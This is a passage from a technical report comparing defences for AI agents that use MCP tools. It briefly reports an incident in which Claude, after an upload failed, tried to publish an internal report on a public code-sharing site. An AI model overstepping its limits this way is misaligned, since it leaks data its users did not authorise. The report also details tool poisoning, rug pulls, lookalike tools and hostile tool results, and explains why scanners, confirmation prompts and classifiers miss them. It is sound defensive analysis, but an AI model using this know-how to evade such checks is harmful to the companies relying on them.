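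Users of postmark-mcp had the package on their own machines, so a company could also have fingerprinted its files and caught the extra line. This doesn't work for a remote server, because its customers don't have the files.

Pinning also fails if the tool was already harmful when somebody approved it, as Invariant's addition tool was, because the pin records the hostile description as the approved one. Careful reading at approval may not prevent this. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, showed that the text a reviewer sees can differ from the text the model receives.

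A pin that covers only the tools' entries also leaves out the server's general instructions, which Trail of Bits' wrapper pins as well.

### Whether hosts ask for approval again

The protocol does not require a host to ask the user for approval again when a server's tools change. Rashidi changed a tool's description after approval on servers built with three independently developed software libraries, and the protocol did not require a new approval in any of the three cases.

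Hosts can still choose to ask for approval when tools change, but the instructions for several popular hosts describe only how the new tool list arrives. Claude Code fetches it during an interactive session when the server announces a change, and Anthropic's guide to these updates mentions no approval step. According to Zapier, whose server connects agents to other applications, Claude Desktop refreshes its tools automatically within a few hours, while Cursor and VS Code refresh theirs when the user reloads the window. These hosts may ask for approval, but a company should not assume that they do.

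ChatGPT is stricter in company workspaces, where it keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools an administrator approved, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. A publisher's later changes have no effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them. In the enterprise and education versions, the administrator sees a comparison of the old and new definitions, and new tools are off by default. Unlike a fingerprint alone, a snapshot lets the model keep using the approved description while the administrator decides about the new one.

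However, calls in the approved format can fail if the live server no longer accepts them. OpenAI acknowledges that the error doesn't prompt the user to seek an update and that nobody notifies the administrator. An employee may therefore have a broken mail tool that the administrator, who could fix it, doesn't know about.

Publishers of public ChatGPT plugins are subject to the same control. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the developer jbrodriguez reported that a small edit to one description had not reached ChatGPT. A reply explained that ChatGPT was using the reviewed snapshot and that the edit needed a new draft, scan, review and publication. In another thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a developer wanted to rewrite descriptions to "improve the hook" so that ChatGPT would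 recognise the tools more easily. Reviewers can therefore expect many innocent edits that are meant to influence the model.

A reply in that second thread also explains that the tool list stays locked, but calls still go to the publisher's live server. Like a fingerprint, ChatGPT's snapshot therefore doesn't detect changes the publisher makes to the code behind an approved description.

The maintainers of the MCP software kit rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report on rug pulls and would rely on hosts reviewing tool calls instead. They objected that the attacker controls change notifications. This objection does not apply to pinning, because the host compares any tool list it receives with the pinned one, whether or not the server announced a change.

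Unlike pinning, reviewing calls can expose a wrong recipient no matter what text misled the model. But somebody has to notice it, and Cursor's window made that difficult in the WhatsApp demonstration. Neither measure would have caught postmark-mcp, whose code added the outside address after any review of the call.

### ETDI: signed definitions and versions

A pin shows that a tool is the same as before, but not who published it. In June 2025, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension of MCP that combines pinning with digital signatures. It would work as follows:

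1. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to hosts. A host might receive public keys with its own software or from a trusted directory.
2. The publisher writes a definition with the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions, and signs all of it with the private key.
3. The host checks the signature with the public key before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or wrong, the host can hide the tool, warn the user or block it.
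4. The user approves the tool and its permissions. The host stores the version number, the permissions and a fingerprint of the definition.
5. At later listings the host compares the new definition with the stored one. It asks for approval again if the version is newer, or if the version is the same but the fingerprint has changed.

Suppose the user has approved version 1.0 of `send_email`. If an outsider edits the description on its way to the host, the signature no longer matches the text and the tool fails at step 3. If the publisher adds a sentence and releases version 1.1, the host asks the user at step 5. A dishonest publisher might sign the new text as version 1.0 to avoid that question, but the fingerprint would reveal the change.

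The paper's pseudo-code gives weaker protection when a server presents an older version. It logs a warning and leaves a place for a policy, but unless a developer adds one, it records the old version as the approved one. An attacker could use this to bring back a signed version with a known flaw. The paper describes the code as simplified, and a one-line rule would fix the problem.

#### What the signature covers

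Bhatt and colleagues write that ETDI counters "tool poisoning", but they use the term to mean a malicious tool that poses as a legitimate one. A signature helps against such impostors because an attacker cannot sign in a publisher's name without that publisher's private key. It does not protect against a hidden instruction in a description that the publisher wrote and signed, because it only confirms that the description has not changed since it was signed.

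The paper's claim to prevent rug pulls also goes too far. Its example is a wallpaper tool that gains approval and later starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading them, while still labelled version 1.0. To detect such changes, the paper suggests adding a fingerprint of the "API contract", a document that lists the requests a publisher's service accepts and the replies it gives. But the contract doesn't describe what the code does with the data, so the wallpaper tool's code could change while its contract, definition and signature stayed the same.

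ETDI's declared permissions could limit the damage in some cases. The user allowed the wallpaper tool only to reach the internet and change the desktop, so a service that checked permissions would deny it access to documents. A local program that opens files directly bypasses such a service, so the company would need to confine the program itself.

The paper also describes a version built on OAuth, a common standard for giving one service limited access to another. A trusted identity provider issues a signed token that names the tool, its version and its permissions. Hosts then need to trust only a few providers instead of collecting a key from every publisher, and a provider can withdraw its approval if somebody steals a publisher's credentials.

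#### What exists so far

The authors link to a modified copy of MCP's Python software kit to show that the design is feasible. They report no measurements of attacks blocked, false alarms or delays. They list several obstacles, including key management, added delay and the difficulty of explaining repeated approval requests to users. Both publishers and hosts would also have to adopt the system. If most honest publishers didn't sign their tools, a host that blocked unsigned tools would block most legitimate ones.

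### A registry that only administrators can change

Two months before *ETDI*, Narajala and colleagues proposed a central registry for companies as a defence against tool squatting. Administrators register the agents, and only administrators can add a tool, after a security review or approval by two people. An agent must prove its identity before it can search the registry, and it sees only the tools that company policy allows it to use.

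In the paper's example, a company registers a tool that summarises text, and analysts' agents may call it up to 1,000 times a day. For each use, the agent requests access from the registry, which checks the agent's identity and the policy. The agent receives a credential that soon expires, so an attacker who steals it can do little with it.

The registry also keeps the approved description of each tool. In one of the attacks the paper describes, an employee edits the description of a genuine company tool. If agents compare the server's description with the registry's copy, they can detect the edit, and the registry works as a pin that the whole company shares.

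Each tool also receives a trust score based on factors such as whether the version is current and whether its components have known flaws. The paper gives the summariser 92 out of 100 but leaves the scoring method to future work. Such a score is better at measuring how well a tool is maintained than whether it is malicious, so a new malicious tool with up-to-date components could score well until somebody reported it.

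The registry's main weakness is that it relies on the people who run it. The authors assume "a trusted administrator", yet their other example attack begins with a rogue administrator who registers a fake code analyser. Requiring approval by two people would make that harder, but the paper makes this optional. The registry also cannot control an agent that connects directly to an outside server, unless the host refuses servers that aren't in the registry.

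The paper outlines how developers could build the system with common software but reports no tests. It lists simulated squatting attacks, by outsiders and by staff, as future work.

### Verified names in the official registry

The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, restricts the names a publisher can use. A publisher who logs in with the GitHub account `alice` can use only names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. A publisher who controls `example.com` can use names that begin with that domain in reverse, such as `com.example/mail`.

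According to the Model Context Protocol's guide for publishers, the owner claims a domain by first putting a public key either in the domain's DNS records (the public entries that direct internet traffic) or in a file at a fixed address on its website. The publisher's software then signs the current time with the matching private key, and the registry uses the published key to check the signature. The registry does not follow redirects when it fetches the file, so the domain's own website must serve it.

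Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name. Ordinary membership is no longer enough, because it would let any member overwrite the organisation's servers.

Publishers can also link a package back to its registry entry. A Docker package, for example, carries a label with the server's registry name, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. To appear in GitHub's own, smaller registry, publishers must also write to the company and ask.

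A verified name proves that the publisher controlled the account or domain when publishing the entry, but not that the account belongs to the company mentioned in the rest of the name. A stranger with the GitHub account `alice` could publish `io.github.alice/example-mail`, and a user who read only the last part might take it for Example's own server. An attacker could also buy a lookalike domain such as `examp1e.com` and get a verified name for it.

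A verified name also doesn't show whether the publisher is honest. A thief who controls a domain passes the same check as an honest company, and an attacker who takes over an honest publisher's account can publish under that publisher's verified name. Still, a thief has to publish under some account or domain, which users can compare with the one they expect and investigators can use as a starting point.

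The registry makes this check when somebody publishes an entry, and the host does not repeat it when it connects. An employee who copies a colleague's configuration file gets no benefit from verified names unless the host or a reviewer looks up the server.

### The measures against the five leak cases

| Leak case | Pinning | Signed definitions | Administrator-run registry | Verified names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
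| Lookalike installed by the user | No help: records the fake as approved | Blocks it if the host trusts only keys from known publishers | Blocks it unless an administrator registers the fake | Helps a user who reads the whole name |
| Lookalike chosen by the agent | No help | Blocks it on the same condition | Blocks it on the same condition | No help unless the host filters by publisher |
| Hidden instruction in a description | Blocks one added after approval | Asks again about one added after approval | Depends on the reviewer for the first version; can detect later edits | No help |
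| Approved tool changed later | Catches new text, misses new code | Asks again about new text, misses new code | Can detect new text, misses new code | No help: the name stays the same |
| Hostile text in a tool's result | No help | No help | Little help: may leave a misled agent with fewer tools | No help |

The entries for signing and the administrator-run registry describe designs that nobody has yet tested against attacks. Signing stops lookalikes only if the host already knows which publishers to trust, because an attacker can also create keys and give a fake mail server a valid signature from an unknown publisher.

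### Adding a fingerprint or publisher to an allowlist entry

A company that builds its allowlist on verified publishers approves a source, including whatever that source releases next. A company that uses fingerprints approves one version. The difference shows when something changes:

| Event | Entry names a verified publisher | Entry contains a fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger offers a remote copy with an identical description | Refused | Accepted, if the entry has no address or publisher |
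| The honest publisher updates the description | Accepted without review | Refused until review |
| An attacker takes over the publisher's account and changes a local server's code | Accepted | Refused until review, if the fingerprint covers the code |
| A remote server's publisher changes only the code | Accepted | Accepted |

A fingerprint of the description cannot identify a server by itself, because anyone can copy the text. An allowlist entry has to pair it with an address, a launch command or a publisher. An entry that requires both the publisher and the fingerprint to match blocks every event in the table except the last.

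A shared fingerprint also helps when a remote server shows the reviewer clean text and sends a victim something else. Every host checks the tool against the reviewer's fingerprint from the allowlist, so the victim's host finds a mismatch and refuses the tool. If each host instead recorded its own fingerprint at its first connection, the victim's host would record the poisoned version and trust it.

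Verifying publishers matters most for local packages. A remote server's web address already ties it to a domain, but nothing tied the npm name postmark-mcp to Postmark. An allowlist that required proof of control over Postmark's domain would have refused every version of the package.

Fingerprints create more work because every update needs a review, including security fixes. Slow reviews leave staff running the flawed version, while hurried reviewers may approve changes out of habit. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp and kept up with its releases would have approved up to 15 harmless versions before the harmful one, in which the reviewer would have had to notice a single added line.

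A company that wants to use tool fingerprints with Claude Code or Copilot has to add a gateway or a wrapper such as the one from Trail of Bits. ChatGPT's workspace controls come closer to having this built in, because an administrator approves both the server's address and a fixed copy of its tools.

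## Scanning, user confirmation and limits on where data can go

A company can approve the right publisher, pin the right version and still pass hostile text to its agents. A reviewer may have missed a hostile instruction in a tool's description, or an agent may open an invoice that an attacker wrote. Some defences therefore work after a tool has connected. Scanners search the tool's text for signs of an attack, confirmation windows let the user stop a call, and data controls limit what a misled agent can send and where.

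### How a scanner judges a description

A rule-based scanner searches tool descriptions for fixed patterns, such as a command to the model or a block of encoded text. It is fast and consistent, but an attacker can reword a description to avoid them. A model-based scanner uses a language model to judge whether a description looks malicious. It can recognise unfamiliar wording, but it can also misjudge an innocent description.

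In *MCP Tools*, an article from the software company Elastic, Beretta, Carlock and Pease built a model-based scanner from one short prompt. They asked a model to look for data theft, misdirection, added web addresses, commands with raised permissions and encoded text, and to give a verdict and a reason for each tool. The model cleared an ordinary addition tool and flagged a quote-of-the-day tool whose description led the agent to skim a fee from payments. The article presents this as a demonstration and gives no error rates.

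MCP-Scan, the Invariant Labs program that also pins tools, combines both methods. It finds the user's servers in the configuration files and fetches their tool descriptions. It runs some checks locally, then sends the tools' names and descriptions to Invariant's own models for further checks. It also looks for descriptions that refer to tools on other servers, which can be a sign of shadowing. Invariant collects the descriptions for research and tells people who don't want to share them not to use the program, so a company with confidential internal tools may need a different scanner.

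Some attacks leave little text to scan. Beretta and colleagues point out that models also take hints from the names of input fields. A field labelled as a summary of the user's environment may be enough to make a model fill in private details, even if the description contains no instruction.

### A rule-based scanner against 45 attacks

Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner with three simple checks and ran it on the poisoned tools from their experiment and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

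| Check | Attack scenarios rejected, of 45 | Harmless descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern, such as a command followed by a tool name or web address | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The scanner rejected 44% of the scenarios, all because of its instruction check. Its encoding check caught nothing because the attacks used a different encoding from the two it looked for.

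In some of the 25 scenarios that got through, the hostile text was outside the description, for instance in a tool's result. In others, the instruction was in the description but was phrased as a company policy, written in another language, built around a file path or hidden in invisible characters. These misses vary in importance, since models never obeyed the instructions hidden in invisible characters but often obeyed those in another language.

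Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool, such as one that included advice to use a different file reader. A stricter rule against such mentions would catch more shadowing but also flag more honest publishers.

A false alarm rate of 7.2% is high when most tools are harmless. Suppose a company scans 1,000 descriptions, 10 of them poisoned, and the scanner performs as it did in this test. It would flag 4 or 5 of the poisoned descriptions and about 71 of the 990 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 17 would be real. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop checking carefully. Shaikh and Montaruli call scanning a partial control that makes the most direct attacks harder, and they recommend also checking tool results and whether descriptions have changed.

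### Why lookalikes give scanners little to find

Dai and colleagues ran five scanners, including Invariant's, on the refined lookalike descriptions that agents had chosen in most cases. For tools from the official MCP reference list, one scanner flagged 4.25% of these descriptions and the other four flagged none. For the MetaTool collection, the highest rate was 6.36%. These percentages are consistent with about 47 descriptions per collection, which would mean roughly two and three flagged descriptions.

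The same scanners did much better against cruder lookalikes. The table shows results for the official list.

| How the attacker wrote the lookalike's description | Flagged by Invariant's scanner | Flagged by a language model acting as detector |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine text inside tags that mark it as important | 100% | 90.1% |
| ToolHijacker, with plain commands to choose the tool | 2.12% | 85.3% |
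| Dai and colleagues' refined text | 0% | 0% |

The refined text reads like ordinary product copy, with no command, secret file or outside address for a scanner to find. The attackers' software also measured how predictable a description was to a language model, and kept revising it until it scored as more natural than the genuine one. A scanner that looked for odd writing would therefore be more likely to flag the genuine description.

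A more sensitive scanner is not an easy solution. Dai and colleagues also tried PromptLocate, which detects injected instructions, and it flagged every genuine description. Tool descriptions tell a model when and how to use the tool, so they all resemble instructions to some degree.

The harmful part of a lookalike is its code, so scanning can catch it in local packages, as it did with postmark-mcp, but not on remote servers. A host could also warn the user when two servers offer the same function, but the warning wouldn't show which one is genuine.

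### What a confirmation window shows

Before running a tool, the coding assistant Cline displays the server's name and the tool's name and description. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the description ends with a command to always choose this tool, which an attentive user could notice and refuse.

The same window would be much less useful against a refined lookalike. The researchers asked 20 people to rank sets of six descriptions, one genuine and five malicious, from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). Each malicious description in a set was written by a different method. Genuine descriptions had an average rank of 4.03 and refined lookalikes 4.00. ToolHijacker's descriptions averaged 2.68 and those in "important" tags 2.57, and both were ranked significantly more suspicious than the genuine ones.

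With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a small difference between 4.00 and 4.03. However, the study asked participants to look for suspicious text, and most people approving an email have no such instruction, so any real difference is unlikely to help users much.

Confirmation is more useful when an attack changes the call itself, for instance by replacing the recipient, provided that the window shows the whole call. Even when it does, the user may not be able to tell what the call will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the confirmation prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script may do anything.

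In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. According to the study, these users did so because answering hundreds of prompts in a session seemed worse to them than the risk.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many harmless prompts tend to approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

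Anthropic tested user confirmation more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its own product, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The testers could see the dangerous command in the prompt. Users would probably refuse a call to a lookalike mail tool even less often, because it has no such visible sign of danger.

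*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, because users may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A host that stops asking for confirmation after several approvals could therefore be removing a safeguard because the user was tired.

Asking users for approval less often may help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask the user to approve a whole plan, and others that ask only when an action would leave a protected area of the machine. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of individual permission requests. This gap suggests that people read plans more closely than individual requests, although part of it must come from users rejecting safe plans that weren't what they wanted.

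### Software that approves calls for the user

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may run. Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. Hostile text in a tool result, such as an invoice, therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a misled agent can't argue for its own action. A separate scanner reads tool results before the agent does and adds a warning if one looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

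In Anthropic's tests, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorised, though the second rate is uncertain because the sample is so small. In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

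Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. An attempt counted as successful if it led to an irreversible harmful action, such as sending out sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode or any other permission check, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection in this test.

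A classifier that compares calls with the user's request should catch many misdirected emails and stolen files, but it is unlikely to catch a lookalike tool. If the user asks to email an invoice to the client, and the agent calls a fake `send_email` with the right invoice and address, the call matches the request.

### One request with private data, outside text and a way out

Limits on data remove at least one of the three conditions in Willison's test for data theft (private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out), so they don't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

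Suppose a user types "Send the signed contract to the client. The address is on the latest invoice." The task requires private data (the contract), outside text (the invoice) and a tool that can send data out (the mail tool). The invoice actually came from an attacker posing as the client. It lists the attacker's address as the contact and contains a hidden instruction to attach a file of passwords.

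A variant of lsaferite's proposal for tainted sessions would stop the theft. Once a session contains both outside text and private data, the host would allow mail only to addresses the user has typed.

| Step | What the session contains afterwards | Where the agent may send mail |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The user's words | Anywhere |
| The agent reads the invoice | Outside text | Anywhere, as there is nothing private to steal yet |
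| The agent reads the contract | Outside text and private data | Only to addresses the user typed |
| The agent tries to mail the invoice's address | Outside text and private data | The host refuses and asks the user for the address |

The host blocks both the contract and the passwords, whether or not the model followed the instructions in the invoice. It would also block the task if the invoice were genuine, because the rule can't distinguish a real client's address from an attacker's. The user has to type the address, and do the same for every new recipient for the rest of the session.

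### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2025, applies finer rules by tracking each piece of data separately. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program before the agent opens any file. For the contract, the program might look like this:

```python
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
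address = ask_reader(invoice, "client's email address")
contract = read_file("contract.pdf")
send_email(address, contract)
```

A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns only the address. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.

The hidden instruction about passwords fails because the program has no step that reads the password file, and the invoice can't add one. The false address is harder to stop because the program does take the address from the invoice, so the labels are needed here. Before `send_email` runs, the software applies a policy, a small piece of code that allows or denies the call and gives a reason. A policy that forbids sending company files to an address from an outside document will deny the call.

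Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any step runs. It can detect that the recipient will come from an untrusted source and report to the planning model which path breaks the rule, so that the model can write a better program. This prevents the agent from wasting work on a plan that would fail at the last step. However, CaMeLoT simplifies how loops behave, so it may reject some safe plans.

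#### Security and lost tasks

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They found that CaMeL leaves a gap because the first agent may copy text from an untrusted document into its instructions to a second agent, which treats those instructions as if they came from its user. In their demonstration, an instruction planted in a database of job applicants reached the agent that sends messages, which emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

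Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the second agent's planning model never reads the untrusted text. For each model, the table gives the share of 949 cases in which an attacker's planted instruction succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
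| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the average improvement comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt their text have beaten every leading model.

CaMeL reduces the number of tasks that agents complete. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total drop was about 14 points, and they gained little security on these tests.

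These experiments used no data policies, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data, such as a wrong address on an invoice. The attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with normal policies and never with strict ones. The strict version also tracks untrusted data that affects what the program does without being copied into a call. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a benchmark.

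#### Poisoned descriptions reach the planner

CaMeL protects the planning model from tool results but not from tool descriptions, which it treats as trusted. The planning model must read the descriptions to write its program. An instruction hidden in a description could therefore add a step that reads the password file, and only a data policy could then stop it. CaMeL also makes the planning model read more publisher text, because the model must know the format of each tool's results in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add that information to every description.

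CaMeL therefore protects well against hostile text in an approved tool's results, but much less well against a malicious publisher. It needs another safeguard, such as an allowlist, to control which publishers' tool descriptions the planner may read.

#### Checking each call against the request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that checks every tool call just before it runs, without trusting the tool's description. The team is different from the one behind *MCP-ITP*. The system records where each argument came from and works out from the user's request which actions the user has authorised. Text that the model or a tool produces can't add to those permissions. If a poisoned description leads the agent to mail a password file, the call fails the check because the user never asked for it.

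The researchers argue that reviewing a tool before approval can't replace this check. Their example is a mail skill whose instructions tell the model how to write the message. An honest version uses a fixed template, while a malicious one has the model copy in a password. The code is identical, so reviewing the code and interface gives the same result for both. A careful reviewer might spot the difference in the instructions, but an attacker can try to word them so that it is hard to notice.

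In tests on eight benchmarks with three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate of any defence in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It lowered agents' task completion rate by at most three percentage points, much less than CaMeL did. The tested version can restore some calls that one of its checks has blocked, so the paper's mathematical guarantees, which apply to a stricter version, don't fully cover it. PACE can also miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

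PACE checks the agent's tool calls but cannot observe what a tool's code does next. If the user asks to send an invoice and the agent passes it to a fake mail tool, PACE authorises the call.

### Restricting the addresses a tool can reach

A company can also restrict which files a local server's process can open and which internet addresses it can connect to. Unlike the previous measures, this limits the server's own code. If the operating system allows a calendar server to contact only the calendar company, code that tries to send data anywhere else fails. The fake cryptocurrency servers would have had trouble downloading their malware under such a rule, provided the host had applied it when starting them.

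Limiting which addresses a server can contact doesn't help if the attacker uses a permitted one. The harmful version of postmark-mcp sent copies of users' emails through Postmark's own service, so a rule that let the server contact only Postmark would have allowed the theft.

Sites that many people can post to cause a similar problem. In an incident Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A company whose developers need that site would probably have it on its network's approved list, so the list alone would not have stopped the upload. Auto mode now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

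Network rules protect least against remote tools. To use a remote mail server, the host must connect to it and send it the email. To the company, sending an invoice to a lookalike server looks the same as sending it to a legitimate one, because both connections are permitted. The company's rules don't apply to what the publisher's computers then do with the invoice. The company can prevent a leak only by not sending the data to that server.

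The list of addresses also takes work to maintain. Anthropic describes its sandbox, a restricted area for running tools, as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and tools that need network access break the isolation. Agents may also complete fewer tasks, as they did on Davidovich and colleagues' restricted computers.

### The measures against the five leak cases

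| Leak case | Scanning descriptions | User confirmation | Data-flow control | Network limits on local tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike installed by the user | Little help if the text is ordinary | Little help: the call is the one the user wanted | Little help: the user authorised the call | Block copies sent to other addresses |
| Lookalike chosen by the agent | Little help, for the same reason | Helps only a user who recognises the wrong server name | Little help, for the same reason | Block copies sent to other addresses |
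| Hidden instruction in a description | Catches direct commands, misses many others | Can expose a wrong recipient or stolen data | PACE checks the resulting call; CaMeL depends on its policies | Little help if a permitted tool sends the data |
| Approved tool changed later | A new scan may catch new text, but misses new code | Can expose a call that new text has altered, but misses new code | Can stop a call that new text has altered, but misses new code | Block new connections, but not copies through a permitted service |
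| Hostile text in a tool's result | No help unless it also scans results | Can expose a wrong recipient or stolen data | Strongest protection, if the policies cover false data | Little help: the mail tool may already send mail |
| Main cost | 9 of 125 harmless descriptions flagged in one test | Interruptions, and attention that fades | 3 to 25 points fewer tasks completed, plus policies to write | Address lists to maintain, and tools that stop working |

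Administrators have to deal with scanner alarms and address lists, while users have to spend time confirming every call. A company can reduce the number of prompts by requiring confirmation only when a call would send private data to a new recipient, but it then depends on accurate data labels to identify those calls.
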